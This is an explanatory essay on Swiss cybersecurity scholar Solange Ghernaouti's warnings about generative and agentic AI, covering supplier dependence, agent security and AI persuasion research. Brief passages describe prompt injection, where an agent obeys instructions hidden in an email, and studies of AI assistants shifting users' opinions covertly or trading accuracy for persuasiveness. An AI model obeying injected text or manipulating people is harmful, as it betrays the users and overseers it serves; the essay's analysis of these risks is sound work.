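# Solange Ghernaouti's public warnings about AI and generative AI

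## Who Solange Ghernaouti is and where she speaks about AI

Solange Ghernaouti is a Swiss and French computer scientist who specialises in cybersecurity. She became a professor at the University of Lausanne in 1987 and is now an honorary professor there. Since 2023 she has warned French-speaking audiences about AI in public lectures and on RTS, the public broadcaster of French-speaking Switzerland. She sees the main danger as dependence on the firms that design or run AI and digital services.

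She talks about both generative AI and AI agents. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code from patterns learned in large amounts of data. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American firm OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the open-source Llama followed soon after, as Monnet and Vos recount in *Le règne de l'IA*, a feature in the University of Geneva's magazine. An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with other software, with little human direction, and "agentic AI" means the use of such systems. For example, a chatbot can draft a reminder about an unpaid invoice, while an agent can find the invoice, send the reminder and update the accounts. The difference matters to a security specialist because someone can still catch a mistake in a draft, whereas an agent's mistake may already have affected other systems.

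Digital sovereignty, another term she uses often, is the ability of a person, organisation or state to control its data, software and infrastructure, and which laws apply to them. For example, a Swiss hospital that stores patient records with a foreign cloud firm may own the records but have little control over the software that handles them, or over which country's courts can demand a copy.

### From designing networks to studying risk

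Born in Algeria in 1958 to French parents, Ghernaouti grew up in Paris and earned a doctorate in computing and telecommunications from the University of Paris VI in 1986. A year later, aged 28, she became the first woman professor at Lausanne's business school, as Brocard recounts in *A pioneer of cyberspace* (2017), a profile in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*. She had designed telecommunications networks before she began working on their security.

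The business school probably explains part of her approach. Her university textbook treats security as a risk manager would, by working out what could go wrong in an organisation, how likely it is, what it would cost and who answers for the loss. In the foreword to the seventh edition, *Cybersécurité* (Ghernaouti, 2022), she lists risk analysis, cybercrime, governance and the strategic and operational management of security among its subjects. An eighth edition had appeared by early 2026, according to the biographical note in Ghernaouti's *Penser la cybersécurité à l'heure des IA agentiques*, the announcement of a lecture she gave that February. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), where she is an associate fellow, credits her with more than 200 publications and more than 25 books in its undated profile, *Prof. Solange Ghernaouti*.

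She also directs the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group at Lausanne and chairs the Fondation SGH, which supports research on what she calls the "cybermonde". She lists herself as founding partner of Heptagone, a digital risk management firm in Geneva, on the title page of her lecture slides *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle* (Ghernaouti, 2023). The firm gives her a commercial interest in audiences taking digital risk seriously, but her argument does not serve that interest very well. In 2026 she objected that AI which is insecure by design feeds the market for security products, and asked who would pay for them, according to Al Mohaize's report *Penser la cybersécurité à l'heure de l'IA agentique* (2026).

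She moved from technical security to politics well before ChatGPT. By 2017, Brocard found her working on the philosophical, social, economic and political sides of security as well as the technical one. Her worries ranged from internet crime to what large computer firms do to private life. She was then campaigning for a "Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace" to set out internet users' rights and the limits of acceptable conduct. She compared the task to climate policy, saying people should think about what kind of cyberspace they want to leave their children. Six years later, she put nearly the same question on one of her last slides.

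On 21 November 2018 Ghernaouti took part in an RTS programme called "Artificial intelligence will change the world", with specialists in medicine, law and data science. The programme is listed in *Search for interventions*, the catalogue of Avis d'expert‧e‧s, a broadcast archive that Swiss universities run with the public broadcasters. In May 2021 she wrote in *Au-delà de la cybersécurité des défis civilisationnels* that the digital industry's main players had come out of the pandemic stronger. She added that society was building itself around digital technology without questioning the new dependencies and weaknesses this created. She wrote this eighteen months before ChatGPT was released, so her critique was not a response to the popularity of generative AI. She came to generative AI with a framework already developed for social networks and cloud services, which may fit the newer technology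 only in part.

Ghernaouti explains most clearly how her concerns about infrastructure lead to AI in a passage she wrote for Lundi de la cybersécurité's newsletter *Cybersécurité et intelligence artificielle*, which announced her October 2023 lecture. She starts with electricity, which computers need to run and which power companies need computers to deliver. Supply chains and vital services need both. Because these infrastructures depend on one another, their risks do too, and a failure can spread through all of them in ways nobody has seen before. People who believe that technology solves every problem then turn to AI to manage the complexity, and she calls this "magical thinking". The AI systems are opaque and need masses of data whose quality nobody can certify. In her view, they therefore add to the complexity, deepen the dependence and leave people with less control.

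The part about electricity is ordinary contingency planning, and few engineers would dispute it. Extending the argument to AI is less convincing, because an opaque system can still reduce a risk that people are able to measure. A bank may not know how its fraud filter decides, for example, but it can count the frauds that get through. Showing that AI makes things worse overall would require comparing the risk it removes with the dependence it adds. Such estimates are routine in risk management, but Ghernaouti's slides contain none. Their statistics concern energy and the environment, for instance that 40 per cent of the world's electricity comes from coal. Veron reports in *Cybersécurité et intelligence artificielle* (2023) that when a listener asked her that evening for scientific sources, she replied that they exist and that other researchers share her views, but that such work struggles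 for funding because the money often comes from the dominant firms. Veron does not record her naming any study, though the slides end with several pages of recommended books.

### Her statements since 2023

RTS broadcast a debate with Ghernaouti titled "Artificial intelligence: will humanity evolve?" on 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. It was for a general audience, many of whom had presumably just tried a chatbot for the first time. The archive also lists a later programme, *AI and information* (Avis d'expert‧e‧s, 2024).

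Ghernaouti next spoke about AI to a more specialised audience, at the Lundi de la cybersécurité, a free monthly lecture series that Gérard Peliks and Béatrice Laurent run from France. The lectures are held online on Monday evenings, and anyone can register by email, but the audience is mostly security professionals and researchers. She had lectured there in April 2021, on power and crime in cyberspace, and in September 2022, on whether cybersecurity can be effective. On 23 October 2023 she gave her first lecture in the series on AI. Her central claim was that AI adds opacity and dependence to a society whose infrastructures are already fragile, and that cybersecurity alone cannot give people back control.

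Generative AI had a small part in that lecture. Ghernaouti spent the first 24 of her 38 slides on cybersecurity, platforms, energy and raw materials. AI came after that, and the words "generative AI" appeared once, in a list with connected speakers and home assistants. She spent more of the AI slides on truth, language and human capacities than on any product. She criticises the digitalisation of society, of which generative AI is the latest stage, rather than ChatGPT in particular.

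Listeners brought up the idea of buying generative AI. The first question of the evening was about a "sovereign" service from Docaposte, a subsidiary of the French postal group. According to Veron, Ghernaouti thought this could be a good idea for an organisation with the skills to develop and maintain such a system. She described the aim as regaining possession of software and data by using open-source models and storing data locally. This is digital sovereignty in practice, and it shows that she does not reject generative AI outright.

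On 14 January 2025 she appeared again on RTS, in the science programme *CQFD*. The archive's summary of *How digital tools shape our neurons* (Avis d'expert‧e‧s, 2025) describes the subject as how AI and digital tools transform people and societies, "for better or for worse". The archive also lists a related RTS broadcast with her from May 2015, on "Facebook's ideal world", which suggests how long she has been discussing such subjects there.

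She returned to the Lundi series on 16 February 2026 to speak about AI agents, and this time the whole lecture was about AI. According to Al Mohaize, it had four parts. Ghernaouti began with individuals and the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that AI could affect. She then covered organisations, security practice, and finally society and biodiversity, where she criticised the questions on the agenda of that month's AI summit in New Delhi. Her central claim was that a company that adopts AI agents has no power over their design and so cannot control all the risks they bring.

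Listeners then asked how to make a system of agents traceable and auditable, and which ways of coordinating agents are the most dangerous. According to Al Mohaize, Ghernaouti answered that nobody today knows how to do the first and that the second question has no answer yet. These answers fit her thesis that companies are adopting agents before anyone has learned to secure them.

In her abstract for that evening, Ghernaouti had promised a way of understanding both the risks of agentic AI and its contributions to the security of organisations. Al Mohaize's account is almost entirely about the risks. Almost the only benefits it mentions are greater ease and speed, and they appear in a question about what is given up to get them. Ghernaouti may have said little about the benefits, or the student may have left them out.

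The lectures also reached far fewer people than the broadcasts. The organisers counted 283 registrations for a December 2021 session and still mentioned that figure with pride more than four years later, in the newsletter for Goldstein's *Cyber & AI à l'horizon 2030* (2026). The fullest written accounts of her views therefore come from talks to a few hundred people at most, nearly all with a professional interest in the subject.

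### The novels

Ghernaouti also published a novel with Philippe Monnin in 2023. *Off* is set in the near future and won the Prix Littéraire Environnement, a French-language environmental prize, in 2025. Three of her slides from October 2023 deal with the passage "from reality to fiction" and back. In them she outlines a story in which human-made technological and environmental risks end in catastrophe and the collapse of society, then points out that digital technology and electricity cannot function without each other. She does not name the novel, but the outline is very likely that of *Off*. If so, the book conveys her warning about interdependent infrastructures, though nothing in the outline concerns AI.

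A second novel with Monnin, about intelligence, was due in March 2026 from the same publisher, Slatkine. The announcement does not describe its plot or argument, so it does not yet add evidence about her views.

### Her own words and other people's

Anyone quoting Ghernaouti on AI needs to check who wrote each source. She wrote the 2021 article and the 2023 slides. Her contributions to the RTS broadcasts are also her own words, but the archive's entries give a title and at most a sentence of description. The entries are good evidence that she spoke on a subject on a given day, but they don't show what she argued.

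The newsletters of the Lundi series are harder to attribute because each combines text from three sources. Peliks writes most of the text, and the enthusiasm for AI in it is his. Ghernaouti's contribution begins where he introduces it and ends where he resumes writing. At the end he prints a chatbot's answer to a question about the evening's theme, from ChatGPT in 2023 and from Gemini in 2026. A hurried reader of the 2026 announcement could easily mistake Gemini's list of ways agents strengthen cyber defence for the speaker's opinion.

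Students wrote the reports of both lectures. Clarisse Veron was then in the first year of a master's degree in cybersecurity and e-health, and Rayan Al Mohaize was in the second year of one in cybersecurity. Both reports are detailed and include reasoning that slides leave out, but they are paraphrases. Veron closes with a clearly marked personal opinion, while Al Mohaize often writes "we", as in "we arrive at the conclusion", which makes it hard to tell the lecturer's conclusion from the student's. The reports also contain small slips. For example, Al Mohaize calls her an emeritus professor, while the announcement uses "honorary". Readers can check the report of the 2026 lecture against her slides and the video recordings, which the organisers put online.

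The two records from 2023, Ghernaouti's slides and Veron's report, use the same terms but sometimes differ in how certain she sounds, which gives a fair idea of the margin of error in these sources. Both include "digital colonialism", her term for a relation in which suppliers extract people's data and steer their behaviour while users grow dependent, and "retenue numérique" (digital restraint), her proposal to limit digital technology to reasoned uses. On one slide, Ghernaouti asks whether AI-based products are bringing in a new "regime of truth", meaning a society's prevailing way of deciding what counts as true. Veron reports this as a question, but a few lines earlier presents it as Ghernaouti's conclusion that such a regime is emerging.

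## How dependence on AI suppliers gives them power

Ghernaouti's case against AI suppliers starts with the history of the internet. The early network had no centre, and a university could run its own mail server and keep its own files without a company as intermediary. Over the following decades, a few very large, often foreign firms came to run the services that most people use to communicate and store data. The slides for Ghernaouti's *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle* describe this as a network architecture "confiscated from users". She calls the result a machine for gathering intelligence and for imposing and controlling behaviour.

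Veron's report for the Lundi de la cybersécurité gives the fullest account of Ghernaouti's argument. The platforms distribute, transmit, process and store data, so a customer who moves to one also hands over security. Subcontractors add to the risk, because one the customer has never heard of can leak the data. The customer then pays to access its own data. Ghernaouti calls these payments rents and says they leave customers dependent on the supplier's prices. One of her slides lists "technofeudalism" without explaining it. She probably means these rents, since the word usually refers to platform owners living off charges for access, much as feudal lords lived off the land.

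Ghernaouti says the dominant firms got a head start in collecting data on a massive scale, which they use to develop AI. As organisations give more of their work to that AI, people lose the know-how to manage without it. The firms also offer schools and universities free equipment and services, which she thinks shapes young people's habits early.

Ghernaouti first uses "digital colonialism" to describe the platforms' power over their customers, who submit to practices they did not choose. Later in the same lecture, she extends the term to people themselves, who become "information systems" that others control remotely. According to Al Mohaize, she said more bluntly in 2026 that the digital economy exists to exploit data, not to protect it, and that people are one more system to extract data from.

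*Derechos humanos y algoritmos* (2026), a Spanish law article, also uses the term, in a section on AI and digital colonialism that discusses indigenous and tribal peoples' sovereignty over their data as part of their territorial rights. The term fits these peoples well, since many of them lost land to colonisers, but it is less apt for a Swiss bank that is rich, signed a contract and can in principle leave. Ghernaouti's best reply to this objection is an example she gave a listener in 2023, of passengers who need a phone to get a bus ticket. The transport company, not the passengers, chose the digital supplier.

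In her op-ed *Gouvernance algorithmique et démocratie, des finalités divergentes ?* (2024), first published on a Swiss academy's blog in July 2023, Ghernaouti argues that whoever directs the writing of code also sets rules for the people who depend on it. Algorithms help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and what people pay for insurance or a journey. Firms can set these rules in private, with their shareholders in mind, without the public debate a parliament would have to hold. She calls the owners of the infrastructure a digital oligarchy and sees no real check on their power yet. When cities, hospitals and schools adopt the firms' methods, she adds, the savings often come from shifting costs to others.

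She overstates part of this when she writes that independent third parties never check these algorithms, apart from some open-source code. Bank supervisors do examine the models large banks use to estimate credit risk. She also says that firms want people to accept "code is law" passively. The American jurist Lawrence Lessig, who made the phrase famous, meant it largely as a warning that programmers were making rules without public debate, which is close to her own view.

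### How well the evidence supports the chain

The link from customers' data to AI is the weakest part of Ghernaouti's argument. It fits social networks and search engines, whose owners learned from users' clicks what to show them next. But generative AI companies trained their large language models mainly on text from the public web, books and computer code. Contracts for business cloud storage often forbid the supplier to train on what the customer stores, so a hospital that moved its records to the cloud did not necessarily help to build ChatGPT. Computing power explains more of the suppliers' advantage. Ghernaouti also raises this, asking on one of her slides who controls the "strike force" of computation.

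Her claim of concentration has better support here. *IA en entreprise*, a guide from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, describes computing and base models (the general models on which others build products) as already consolidated outside Europe. That does not show how much power the suppliers have over their customers, since they compete with one another and a customer who can switch has some bargaining power.

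That bargaining power disappears if switching costs too much. At a 2026 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a witness said that suppliers generally exploit locked-in organisations by raising prices excessively, and called this "massive". This supports Ghernaouti's point about rents, but it is one witness's testimony, and the witness's organisation had not yet published its study of the increases.

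AI can make it even harder to leave a supplier. Institut Montaigne warns of "captive dependence", in which a firm's know-how, processes and memory of past decisions become entangled in a proprietary system whose price and development it does not control. For example, the hundreds of small corrections through which staff have taught an agent how the company treats late payers are much harder to export than a folder of invoices. But the think tank also expects agents to shift value from designing models to integrating them into businesses. This could leave room for firms that build no models of their own.

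The supplier's nationality matters less than Ghernaouti's talk of foreign firms might suggest. At another hearing of the Assemblée nationale, a speaker presenting the view of Anssi, the French cybersecurity agency, said that whether a supplier is "European or non-European" is not always the best test of dependence. A Swiss supplier that uses a closed file format can also make it hard for customers to switch.

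By 2026 Ghernaouti was calling the result of this dependence a "digital monoculture", a single way of doing AI that states and powerful firms dictate. Just as one disease can destroy a whole crop of a single potato variety, a flaw in a model that thousands of organisations use exposes all of them at once. Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

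Rival US and Chinese AI models often share weaknesses because their makers build them in much the same way. For security, the market can therefore be a "monoculture" even though it has two competing camps. C4DT, a digital trust centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL, described a US and Chinese "duopoly" in its notice for a conference in November 2026.

### What AI agents add

Ghernaouti calls agentic AI "more AI in the AI", by which she means more complexity, more risk and more dependence. A chatbot is already a black box, because its users cannot inspect how it reaches its results. A system of agents contains several black boxes that pass work to one another and draw on outside data and tools. She asks how a company can stop a compromised agent from spreading the problem to other agents, and how it can decide what each agent may access when that depends on the context.

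The company may not even know about some of its agents, and it can't audit a system without knowing it exists. "Shadow AI" means staff using AI without their employer's approval, for example when an accountant connects a private agent to the office mailbox to save time. Microsoft, which sells software for managing agents, warns that companies often build agents into their systems without explicit governance. The World Economic Forum (2026) advises company boards to demand a "shadow agent audit" to find informal automation inside the organisation. Ghernaouti, who complained in 2023 about the Forum's influence on research, agrees with it on this point.

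Ghernaouti asks who pays to secure AI. *AI & cybersecurity*, from CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital technology, describes one burden on adopters. When a supplier publishes a patch, it also reveals the flaw being repaired, which attackers can use AI to exploit quickly. Organisations that already struggle to keep their systems up to date then have even less time to install the patch.

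Suppose a regional bank gives its loan applications to AI agents like those in CIANum's *Les intelligences artificielles à l'heure de la vague agentique* (2026). The agents identify the client, verify the client's identity and prepare a credit decision for a person to validate. An American supplier designed the model they all use. One agent misreads a scanned payslip and records a salary of 58,000 francs instead of 85,000, and the next recommends a refusal based on that figure. A credit officer with sixty files to review sees a tidy summary and approves the refusal. The applicant goes without a loan, and the bank pays for the subscription, the added security and any complaint. Only the supplier can change the model, but it pays nothing unless the contract or the law requires it to.

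The officer is supposed to catch such mistakes but is in a poor position to do so. Bertolucci's *Quand l'IA active les biais et la déresponsabilisation des décideurs*, a literature review, finds that AI presented as only a decision aid can lead people to approve its output passively. Ghernaouti goes further and says that managers carry out the AI's orders and face an algorithmic power they cannot control.

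That is too strong in the bank's case. Its managers could have required the system to show the payslip beside the recorded salary, or had staff recheck one refusal in ten. The Gouvernement du Québec recommends that public bodies use similar controls, including limited access, logs, a named person in charge and a way to return to manual work. These controls limit the harm a wrong answer can cause without changing the model.

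### Why she thinks agents are hard to secure

Ghernaouti argues that a company can have only two of speed, intelligence and security in an AI system, because security always needs limits and AI removes them. An agent is useful because it can open files or send money without asking, so each permission the company withholds makes it safer but less useful.

The three do conflict, but she does not show that a company has to give up any one of them entirely. The World Economic Forum says a company gives up "a portion of peak optimization" for safety. The bank could let its agents approve small loans at once and send every refusal and every large loan to a person with time to read the file. Only the decisions sent to that person would be slower.

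Ghernaouti considers "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots present as fact, a normal result of how language models are designed, because a model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given by the same process whether the result is true or false. Security monitoring often looks for departures from normal operation, so it may miss a fluent false answer. Developers can still reduce the error rate through further training or by having the model consult documents before it answers.

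Ghernaouti thinks integrity is the hardest of the classic aims of information security to achieve with AI. Integrity means that nobody has corrupted the data or the system. Engineers know how to keep data confidential with authentication and encryption, and how to keep a system available with spare machines. They can check the integrity of an ordinary file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's. The same test on a trained model can show that nobody has altered it since its release, but not whether someone had planted false or malicious material in the training data. Errors can also spread when the system is in use, because one agent's wrong output becomes another's input, as happened with the salary at the bank.

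This is also why she thinks AI is incompatible with "zero trust", the principle of verifying every request and taking nothing on faith. Nobody can vouch for the mass of data that went into the model. Microsoft still recommends applying zero trust to agents by giving each one its own identity, minimal and temporary permissions, and complete logs. It says this makes an agent identifiable, traceable and revocable instead of an autonomous black box.

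Both can be right, because Microsoft's controls limit what an agent can reach, while Ghernaouti worries about what shaped its judgement. Even an agent with carefully chosen permissions may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email, which is known as prompt injection. Dora (2026), in *Sécurité des agents IA*, cites the researcher Johann Rehberger's collection of real exploits, in which prompt injection undermines confidentiality, integrity and availability.

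Confidentiality is less settled than Ghernaouti suggests. Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal warned in a February 2026 panel that AI agents can reach a user's entire file system and online accounts, according to Digital Watch's summary, *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026). Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but an agent with full access to one of them could read it on arrival.

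Attackers had made little use of these openings by May 2026, when Dora spoke of many AI incidents but few attackers. Dora compared this gap to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien life in such a large universe. Attackers may have had easier targets. Al Mohaize's account of Ghernaouti's lecture includes no estimate of how likely an attack is.

Ghernaouti has remarked that people were not good at cybersecurity before AI and still are not with it. This leaves out formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has a given security property. A proof covers every input within its stated bounds, while ordinary testing tries only some inputs. A separate program can check each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote it. This answers part of her objection to black boxes, because outsiders can verify some of the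 work an opaque system produces.

These proofs suit ordinary code, for which engineers can state exactly what must never happen, such as a memory error. They are much harder to apply to the behaviour of a large trained model, which depends on billions of learned numbers. "Reads every payslip correctly" is also very hard to define in terms a proof checker could use. At the bank, such proofs could help secure the software that opens the scan, but not the agent's reading of it.

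### Where she places the fault

Ghernaouti blames business models and managers for all this, more than the technology. In 2026 she said that technical solutions are always possible and that the problem comes from organisations and their managers' decisions. Al Mohaize reports these in one passage as decisions about how suppliers design their models, and in another as decisions about how much autonomy adopters give to agents. She traces both kinds of decision to an economy that depends on profit and ever-rising consumption. On a 2023 slide, she describes calls to trust digital technology as a way of diverting attention while the industry imposes new uses too fast for anyone to secure them.

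This is hard to reconcile with some of her other statements. If technical solutions are always possible, companies are not helpless, and managers who only carry out the AI's orders can hardly be to blame. Her position makes more sense if managers are responsible for adopting the agents and lose control afterwards. This reading fits her advice to a company that was digitalising its services with AI, which was to think about what it would lose by using AI and what it could do without AI by working differently.

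Ghernaouti does not discuss AI that pursues its own goals in her slides, the op-ed or the reports of the two lectures. Her remark about managers under the AI's orders comes closest, but it concerns the managers' loss of control, not any intention in the software. In the op-ed, she quotes the journalist Hubert Guillaud on the "objectives" that people assign to computation. The announcement of her 2026 lecture mentions agents whose objective may change over time, but Peliks, the organiser, wrote that passage.

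Her warnings would therefore apply even to agents that do exactly what their suppliers intended. The warnings leave out the possibility that an agent pursues the goal people gave it by means that neither the supplier nor the customer wanted. Better managers and a different business model might make that less likely, but they would not solve the technical problem.

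## How AI could manipulate people and weaken their autonomy

Ghernaouti thinks AI affects people's minds through manipulation and delegation. In manipulation, generated content and targeted messages blur the difference between true and false until perception counts for more than fact. In delegation, people hand decisions and skills to software, lose the know-how and come to believe they cannot do without the software. She often doesn't separate the two, but they require different evidence. Manipulation implies that somebody is trying to influence somebody else, whereas people can lose a skill by relying on accurate software that nobody designed to mislead.

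### When perception counts for more than fact

In her October 2023 lecture, Ghernaouti discussed manipulation as a security specialist. According to Veron's report for the Lundi de la cybersécurité, she said conflicts in cyberspace now include struggles over influence, and that AI has become inseparable from them. She asked whether code and information are "weapons of mass destruction", since attackers can use code to destroy systems and information to sway opinion. On her slide about information warfare, she welcomed listeners to the age of opinion, perception and assertions.

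Ghernaouti argues that because people see more and more of the world through software, anyone who can alter the data can alter what people take to be real. Deepfakes, AI-generated recordings or images of real people doing things they never did, make this easier, and social networks already have what she calls a culture of the fake. People also become transparent to the firms that collect their data but cannot see how the algorithms work. According to Al Mohaize, she added in 2026 that AI is everywhere, always on and invisible, and that it processes people's data in ways they have not consented to.

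Suppose that, two days before an election, a recording circulates in which a candidate admits to taking bribes. If it is fake, some voters may believe it. If it is genuine, the candidate can call it a deepfake, and voters who know how good deepfakes are may accept the denial. The American legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this second effect the "liar's dividend". It supports Ghernaouti's point because facts become less persuasive even though nobody has fallen for a fake.

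Ghernaouti's claim that perception now matters more than fact is less well supported, because it describes a change over time and she offers no earlier period for comparison. Newspapers and politicians misled people long before language models existed. Académie des technologies (2024), the French academy of technology, treats online disinformation as part of a wider manipulation of content that also involves traditional media and political actors. Institut Nicod (2025), a Paris centre for the study of the mind, goes further and calls disinformation a relatively marginal part of a larger information crisis.

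The institute also objects to explaining disinformation only by irrationality and credulity. Someone may share a false story about a politician without quite believing it, to show friends which side they are on. Better detection of fakes would not change that person's behaviour. Ghernaouti asks on one slide how to distinguish the true from the false, which is relevant to people who have been fooled but not to those who don't much care whether a story is true. Her criticism of the platforms' business model is closer to the institute's approach, which also looks for structural causes.

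### What the persuasion experiments found

In *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation*, Ienca (2023) discusses "arational" influence on behaviour, which bypasses people's reasoning. A chatbot that gives a voter good arguments is persuading them, but it is manipulating them if it exploits their loneliness or hides whose interests it serves.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people in the United States each held a short online debate on a set proposition, against either another person or OpenAI's model GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

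With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than in a debate between two people without personal information. For example, if a participant had a one-in-three chance of reaching a given level of agreement after debating a person, the chance after debating the informed GPT-4 would be a little under one in two. Without the personal facts, the researchers could not distinguish GPT-4's advantage from chance.

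This fits Ghernaouti's worry about transparent people, and it took only half a dozen facts that any advertiser would hold. But about three-quarters of the participants who faced GPT-4 recognised that their opponent was an AI, and it persuaded them with arguments they could read and answer. The study shows that a model can persuade people, but it provides little evidence about whether they can still tell true from false.

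Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They compared 19 language models on more than 700 political issues in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation made little difference to how persuasive the models were, which weakens the GPT-4 finding that best supports Ghernaouti. Extra training and instructions to pack in information had much larger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. This supports her warnings, since a campaign that optimised a chatbot only for winning votes could make it less truthful without asking it to lie.

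AI writing suggestions are a better example of manipulation because people hardly notice their influence. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in all. Participants wrote short texts about subjects such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested sentence completions that always favoured one side. Afterwards, the opinions they stated had moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias or its influence on them. Similar arguments shown as plain text had a weaker effect, and warning people about the bias before or after the task did not prevent the shift.

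The failed warnings matter most for Ghernaouti's case. People knew the tool was biased and their opinions still shifted, so education may offer little protection. A supplier that wanted to shift opinion on, say, data protection could do so by changing the sentence endings its tool suggests to millions of users, without publishing any false statements.

However, both the debates and the writing tasks took place in conditions that favour influence. The researchers paid participants for their attention and fixed the subject, and nobody else was there to argue the other side. The Académie des technologies found that the relation between exposure to disinformation and a change of attitude was still poorly understood and needed more study. Experiments since then have partly filled that gap by showing that AI can change opinions when people engage with it. In daily life, though, people who encounter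 false content may scroll past it, already agree with it or soon hear a colleague contradict it.

AI can also persuade people away from false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans discussed with a GPT-4 model a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect remained two months later. Ghernaouti's 2023 slides on truth cover only AI's harms, whereas the French academy's full report, Académie des technologies (2025), includes a section on AI's positive role against misinformation, under the Greek word *phármakon*, which means both remedy and poison.

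### A new regime of truth

AI could change what people believe by becoming the place where they look things up. Ghernaouti has this in mind when she asks about a new "regime of truth". The phrase comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that every society has accepted procedures for separating true from false, and people with the standing to apply them. Courts and universities are examples.

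In the slides that lead up to her question, Ghernaouti describes AI as modelling and simulating "all human affairs". She gives it four features: a single source, real time, the status of an authority and a utilitarian spirit. She does not explain them, but they could matter to a patient who asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. A search engine lists pages from a hospital, a manufacturer and a forum, and the patient has to decide which to trust. A chatbot gives one fluent answer within seconds, shaped to be useful, and may leave out disagreement among the sources. The French essayist Éric Sadin had similarly argued in 2018 that AI was acquiring the power to state the truth.

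In her next slide, she connects this to language. She cites Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *1984*, which the state shrinks so that people can no longer put dissent into words. She then gives a formula in which digital encoding plus computer processing equals "a representation of reality". She adds that a map is not the territory, and refers to *The Treachery of Images*, René Magritte's painting of a pipe with a caption saying it is not a pipe. When a listener asked about data quality, she replied that it depends on what people capture, keep and throw away, and compared such data to a medicine developed for one population rather than for everyone.

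This part of her argument holds up. The Académie des technologies also traces biases in language models to training data that are not neutral, whether or not their publishers intended it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) has a chapter on "cognitive standardization", which covers how content, language and cultural references grow more alike. But she goes too far in claiming, in Veron's account, that people are turning into machines forced to think in binary terms. Computers store text as ones and zeros, but that doesn't force a chatbot's readers into yes-or-no thinking.

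AI has become a regime of truth in Foucault's sense if institutions let its answers settle questions. In June 2023, four months before the lecture, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The court relied on the law reports rather than ChatGPT's answers. But private habits can change faster than courts, and unlike a judge, someone who asks a chatbot about a drug doesn't have opposing lawyers to check the answer.

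In 2026, according to Al Mohaize, Ghernaouti spoke of a "war of narratives", notably between American and Chinese models, that is bringing people into a "regime of belief". Competing models imply at least two sources, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a single source. Both descriptions can still be true, because people normally use one assistant and see only its version unless they compare it with others.

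Al Mohaize does not specify what these narratives are about. They may be the views that models convey. When the Chinese firm DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in early 2025, it refused to answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, while American chatbots described them. Ghernaouti told a listener in 2026 that a model reflects its designers' view of data security, which may be American or Chinese. The narratives may also be stories about AI itself, told by two countries that each want the world to buy their systems. The word "belief" fits this reading, as does a 2023 slide on which Ghernaouti asked whether "artificial trust" is a new creed.

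### Handing over decisions and skills

Stories about AI lead people to delegate to it. In 2026, a listener asked Ghernaouti how anyone could control agents whose responses nobody can predict, when ordinary systems are already hard to control. She called this a major contradiction and said that promises and narratives sustain the idea that AI has become indispensable. Al Mohaize quotes her as saying that people's minds have been "colonised" by it.

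In 2023, Ghernaouti applied the term "planned obsolescence" to humans as well as machines, describing how people hand a task to software because it is quicker, stop practising, and eventually cannot do it or judge whether someone else has done it well. By then they cannot do without the software, even if they could at first. For example, a bank credit officer who approves AI summaries all day may still know how to read a loan file, but a colleague hired next year who has only ever seen summaries may not.

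The title of Ghernaouti's January 2025 RTS broadcast, in the Avis d'expert‧e‧s archive, framed the subject in terms of neurons. Five months later, Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), now the most quoted study on the subject. They asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one had no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

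Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and the unaided writers could use it. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connectivity than the unaided writers had, and the researchers wrote of "cognitive debt", but that finding is based on nine people. Lower brain activity is also to be expected during an easier task, just as a cyclist's heart beats more slowly on an electric bicycle, and it does not by itself show damage.

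Every tool changes the brain. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a discussion with the philosopher Anne Alombert, Henri Verdier pointed out that learning to read connects the brain areas for sight and hearing, which biologists regard as a biological transformation. Few people regret that change. Alombert's concern was closer to Ghernaouti's, that people become dependent on the technology and can no longer do without it. Researchers have to take the tool away and see what people can still do to know whether this is happening.

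In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant, then tested them all without it. The AI group averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and had not finished significantly faster. The sample is no larger than the MIT study's, but a test score is much easier to interpret than brain connectivity. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

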